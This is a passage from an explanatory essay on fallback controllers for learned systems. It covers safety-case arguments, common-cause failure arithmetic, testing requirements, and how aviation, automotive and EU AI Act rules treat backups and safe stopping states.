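In one application, the system sets up simulations of the airflow around aircraft. In 100 attempts on unfamiliar shapes, it raised the share of simulations that converged on a solution from under 1% to 74%. A failed attempt wastes computing time but harms nobody, so this is a low-risk use of a learned model. However, a simulation can converge even if the system has set up the wrong shape, so convergence doesn't prove that the answer is right.

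No solver can decide whether an AI agent should send a particular email or sign a contract. The usual check is to have a person approve the action, but that person can be wrong, as the remote agent was about the school bus in Austin.

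## How safety cases and standards argue for bounded failure

Before a machine with a learned controller goes into service, someone has to decide whether its fallback is good enough to rely on. In industries such as nuclear power and railways, the developer makes the argument for this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts from a claim about risk and divides it into smaller claims, until a proof, a test or a service record can support each one. An assessor then looks for flaws in the argument.

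The top claim has to be about the whole machine. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model's strong benchmark scores do not establish that the system around it fails safely in unfamiliar conditions. Even a formal proof about the model helps only if it connects to a requirement on the system. For the braking car, whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can, the top claim might be that the car hits an obstacle less than once per million hours. Five smaller claims would support it:

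1. The developer has listed every hazard that matters, such as a stalled car or a wet road.
2. The monitor detects each hazard while the car can still stop.
3. Full braking then stops the car in time.
4. The learned controller cannot interfere, for example by overwriting the monitor's memory.
5. The learned controller and the fallback do not fail together, except very rarely.

The stopping-distance formula shows when the monitor must switch, and tests on a real car can check the formula's values for grip and delay. Separate processors can keep the learned controller out of the fallback's memory. It is harder to show that the list of hazards is complete or that the two controllers share no weakness, because both claims assume that nobody has overlooked anything. A missing hazard can invalidate the whole argument, since nobody will have designed the monitor or the fallback to handle it.

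Zheng and colleagues recommend writing down the conditions each learned component needs, such as a certain sensor quality or a maximum delay, and the requirements its outputs should meet when those conditions hold. This gives the assessor a list of assumptions to challenge, and the monitor can check some of them while the machine runs.

### When both parts fail together

Suppose the learned controller needs the fallback once per 1,000 hours, and the fallback fails once per 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). If these failures are independent, the machine has one accident per million hours, even though neither component is very reliable.

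Now suppose that 1% of rescues have a cause that also disables the fallback, such as mud on a sensor that both controllers use. The accident rate is

r × (c + (1 − c)f)

where r is the number of rescues per hour, c is the share of rescues with such a common cause, and f is the fallback's failure rate in the others. With c = 0.01, the result is 11 accidents per million hours. The table shows the effect of other assumptions.

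| Assumption | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 |
| 1% of rescues have a common cause | 11 |
| 1% have a common cause, but the fallback otherwise fails a tenth as often | 10 |
| 0.1% of rescues have a common cause | 2 |
| Independent failures, but the monitor misses 1 rescue in 1,000 | 2 |
| Independent failures, plus one false alarm per 100 hours | 11 |

Making the fallback ten times more reliable barely helps when most failures come from causes that disable both the predictor and the fallback, so a developer with a limited budget should probably look for those causes first. False alarms matter because each one triggers the fallback, which could then fail. The last row is based on the assumption that the fallback fails as often when it is triggered needlessly as when it is needed.

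A share of 1% is at the low end of the range for sensors in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard includes a scoring method for estimating what share of a redundant part's dangerous failures will also affect its partner, and its basic estimates for sensors run from 1% to 10%. The share could be much higher for driving software, because some scenes are hard for any planner. In the simulation by Le Large and colleagues, the rule-based plan also failed verification in about a third of the steps in which the learned plan did. The car brakes when both plans are rejected, so these failures are not themselves accidents. But if the share in the example were a third, the machine would have over 300 accidents per million hours.

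The usual defence against common-cause failure is to make the two parts different. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault shared by identical copies, and the established remedy is diverse design. Sha put more weight on simplicity than on diversity. A short braking program is simpler than a neural network and different from it, but neither advantage helps if both read the same muddy sensor.

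### Demonstrating a failure rate by testing

If a fallback fails on average once per 1,000 demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 tests. About 3,000 tests without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is no worse than one in 1,000. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot had 70 interventions without a violation at its safest setting, about a fortieth of the 3,000 needed.

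In ordinary service, with one rescue per 1,000 hours, 3,000 rescues would take 3 million hours, or 300 days for a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day. But 3 million hours without an accident would also show directly, with the same confidence, that the accident rate is below one per million hours. Measuring the fallback separately therefore saves time only if engineers can provoke rescues on a test track or in a simulator.

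Provoked rescues are much easier to collect, but they include only the causes that the engineers thought of. If a common cause were behind 1% of the rescues that occur in service, a fair sample of 300 rescues would include at least one such case 95% of the time. But nobody knows what mix of causes would make a sample fair until the machine has been in service for some time.

An update to the learned controller can also make old tests less relevant. The fallback stays the same, but it may have to take over at higher speeds or closer to obstacles than before. The number of successful tests may then no longer reflect how the updated machine performs, but a proof that covers every state in the recoverable region still holds.

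### Standards for aircraft

The standard closest to the Simplex architecture is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269. ASTM, an international standards body, wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft. In F3269, the unverified part is the "complex function" and the fallback is the "recovery function". The complex function can be a neural network, or software from another industry whose source code nobody can inspect. The other components are the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and an input manager that checks incoming data. The designer has to develop all of these to a level of assurance that depends on a separate safety assessment.

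F3269 requires the designer to work out the system's coverage, the set of conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function both work. Suppose a delivery drone has a parachute that works above 40 metres and a landing controller that works in winds below 8 metres per second. Its monitor uses a camera that needs daylight. By day, the drone has coverage if it is above 40 metres or the wind is below 8 metres per second. At night it has none, even though the parachute would still open. Since F3269 allows use only within the coverage, this drone could not fly at night. It also could not take off in a strong wind, because it would have to climb through the lowest 40 metres without a working fallback.

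Under F3269, the recovery function may use only data that the input manager has checked, and only the monitor may control which source the switch selects. However, the standard recommends but does not require partitioning the components from one another, and its main text has no specific requirement to rule out common causes of failure. Designers address those in the safety assessment, for which F3269 refers them to other aerospace documents. One of these, ARP4761, includes methods for common-cause analysis.

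ASTM also allows a person to act as either the complex function or the recovery function. An appendix gives the example of a generic ground-collision avoidance system with the pilot as the complex function. ASTM notes in a footnote there that a pilot's licence does not fully address the ways people can fail. This problem is arguably worse when a person is the recovery function, because F3269 defines a recovery function as one with sufficient evidence behind it.

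F3269 is meant partly to let developers update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, but it advises them not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. One reason to follow this advice is that halving the number of rescues halves the accident rate, including accidents with a common cause.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has published a concept paper with guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Under this guidance, the applicant first gathers evidence about how the developers trained and tested the model and how well its users can understand its outputs. If the remaining risk is too high, the applicant adds another layer of protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup system. This is more flexible than F3269, but an applicant who is confident in the training evidence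 may add no fallback.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

### The minimal risk condition for cars

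SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 3 car may rely on a person who is ready to take over, but a Level 4 car has to reach the minimal risk condition without help.

J3016 defines terms but sets no requirements. The 2021 edition's examples of a safe state range from stopping in the current lane to driving back to a depot, depending on the fault and the surroundings. The maker therefore chooses the safe state, and the definition doesn't limit how much risk may remain. A car that stops in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, as some did in Wuhan, could arguably meet the definition.

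UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When such a system reaches its limits, its first fallback is to ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the second fallback is an automatic stop. The car must begin to slow down, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, which is a realistic time for an alert driver to respond.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which may have no driver on board and so must bring themselves to a minimal risk condition. The version adopted in 2022 suggests an overall target of one death per ten million hours, though a manufacturer can justify another measure. The machine with one accident per million hours would meet this target if no more than one accident in 10 was fatal. If a common cause also disabled the fallback in 1% of the cases where it was needed, no more than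 one accident in 110 could be fatal.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including resilience to errors and faults. Under the article, developers "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A backup is therefore one option among several, and the sentence does not require it to be independent of the learned part. Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives one example, a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when the system meets an anomaly or leaves its set limits.

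The maker decides what a safe interruption is. Article 14 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, on human oversight, expects that a person can, where appropriate, stop the system in a safe state. This is difficult for machines such as walking robots, which have to keep their balance after the stop command. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in Article 15's robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

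Article 15 does not apply yet. An amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses. The list includes safety components in road traffic management, which could cover a learned traffic-light controller. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to many of the machines that need a feedback floor. Cars and aircraft come under their own sectors' laws, which are to incorporate corresponding requirements later. The amendment moved machinery, including industrial robots, into the same group. An artificial pancreas is a medical device, so Article 15 should apply to it directly if it needs outside assessment, although the Commission may limit requirements that medical-device law already covers. A maker that sells at least one unit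 of a design before the deadline can keep selling that design without meeting the new rules until it changes the design significantly.

Makers also have little official guidance on what counts as an adequate backup. A system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is treated as complying with the parts of the AI Act that those standards cover. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk AI had been published by then, and it covers quality management.

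| Document | Is a separate fallback mandatory? | Can a person be the fallback? | Who chooses the safe state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Yes, with its own evidence | Yes | The designer |
| EASA concept paper | Only if other evidence leaves too much risk | Yes | The applicant, under existing aviation rules |
| SAE J3016 | No, it only defines terms | At Level 3 | The maker |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, an automatic stop | Yes, the driver acts first | Mostly the regulation |
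| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The vehicle must be able to stop safely | Not as the only fallback | Partly the maker |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No, it is one option | Article 14 covers human oversight | The maker |

None of these documents sets a numerical limit on the share of failures that the learned part and its fallback may have in common, although that share largely determined the accident rate in the calculation above. A fixed limit might not help much, since nobody could verify a very small one by testing. A requirement to list every sensor, power supply, computer and data source that the two parts share would be easier to check.

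### The handover between controllers

A common objection to fallbacks is that people trust them too much because they are simple. Engineers can prove a great deal about a simple controller, so the safety case may contain plenty of evidence about the fallback but little about the switch to it. Several of the failures described earlier, including the crash of Air France 447, happened at or just after a handover. If one handover in 200 fails, the machine in the example has 6 accidents per million hours instead of 1, even if the fallback works very well once it is running.

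Confidence in a familiar design has misled assessors before. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. One reason was that many of the people responsible for the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. People could easily make the same assumption about a braking routine that everybody understands.

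Assessors can treat the handover as a claim that needs its own evidence. F3269 supports this approach by requiring the designer to account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jumps in the output during a switch, and have the fallback's output ready when the monitor selects it.

The braking car had to switch to its fallback at least 36.4 metres from an obstacle, assuming the monitor checked every 0.1 seconds and the brakes responded at once. If selecting and starting the fallback takes another 0.2 seconds, during which the car may still be accelerating, the distance rises to 42.5 metres. A car that still switched at 36.4 metres could hit the obstacle at 8.6 metres per second (31 km/h). A test that begins with the brakes already on leaves out this delay, so to count toward the 3,000 demands, a test has to begin with the learned controller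 in charge and heading toward a hazard.

This answers the objection only for handovers that engineers can repeat thousands of times. They cannot test a crew's response to a surprise failure at high altitude by repeating it 3,000 times, because the crew would come to expect the failure and respond better. A capped learned term on top of permanent feedback needs no handover, so its safety case has to show instead that the cap holds, that the feedback has enough actuator range in reserve, and that the feedback sensors keep working.
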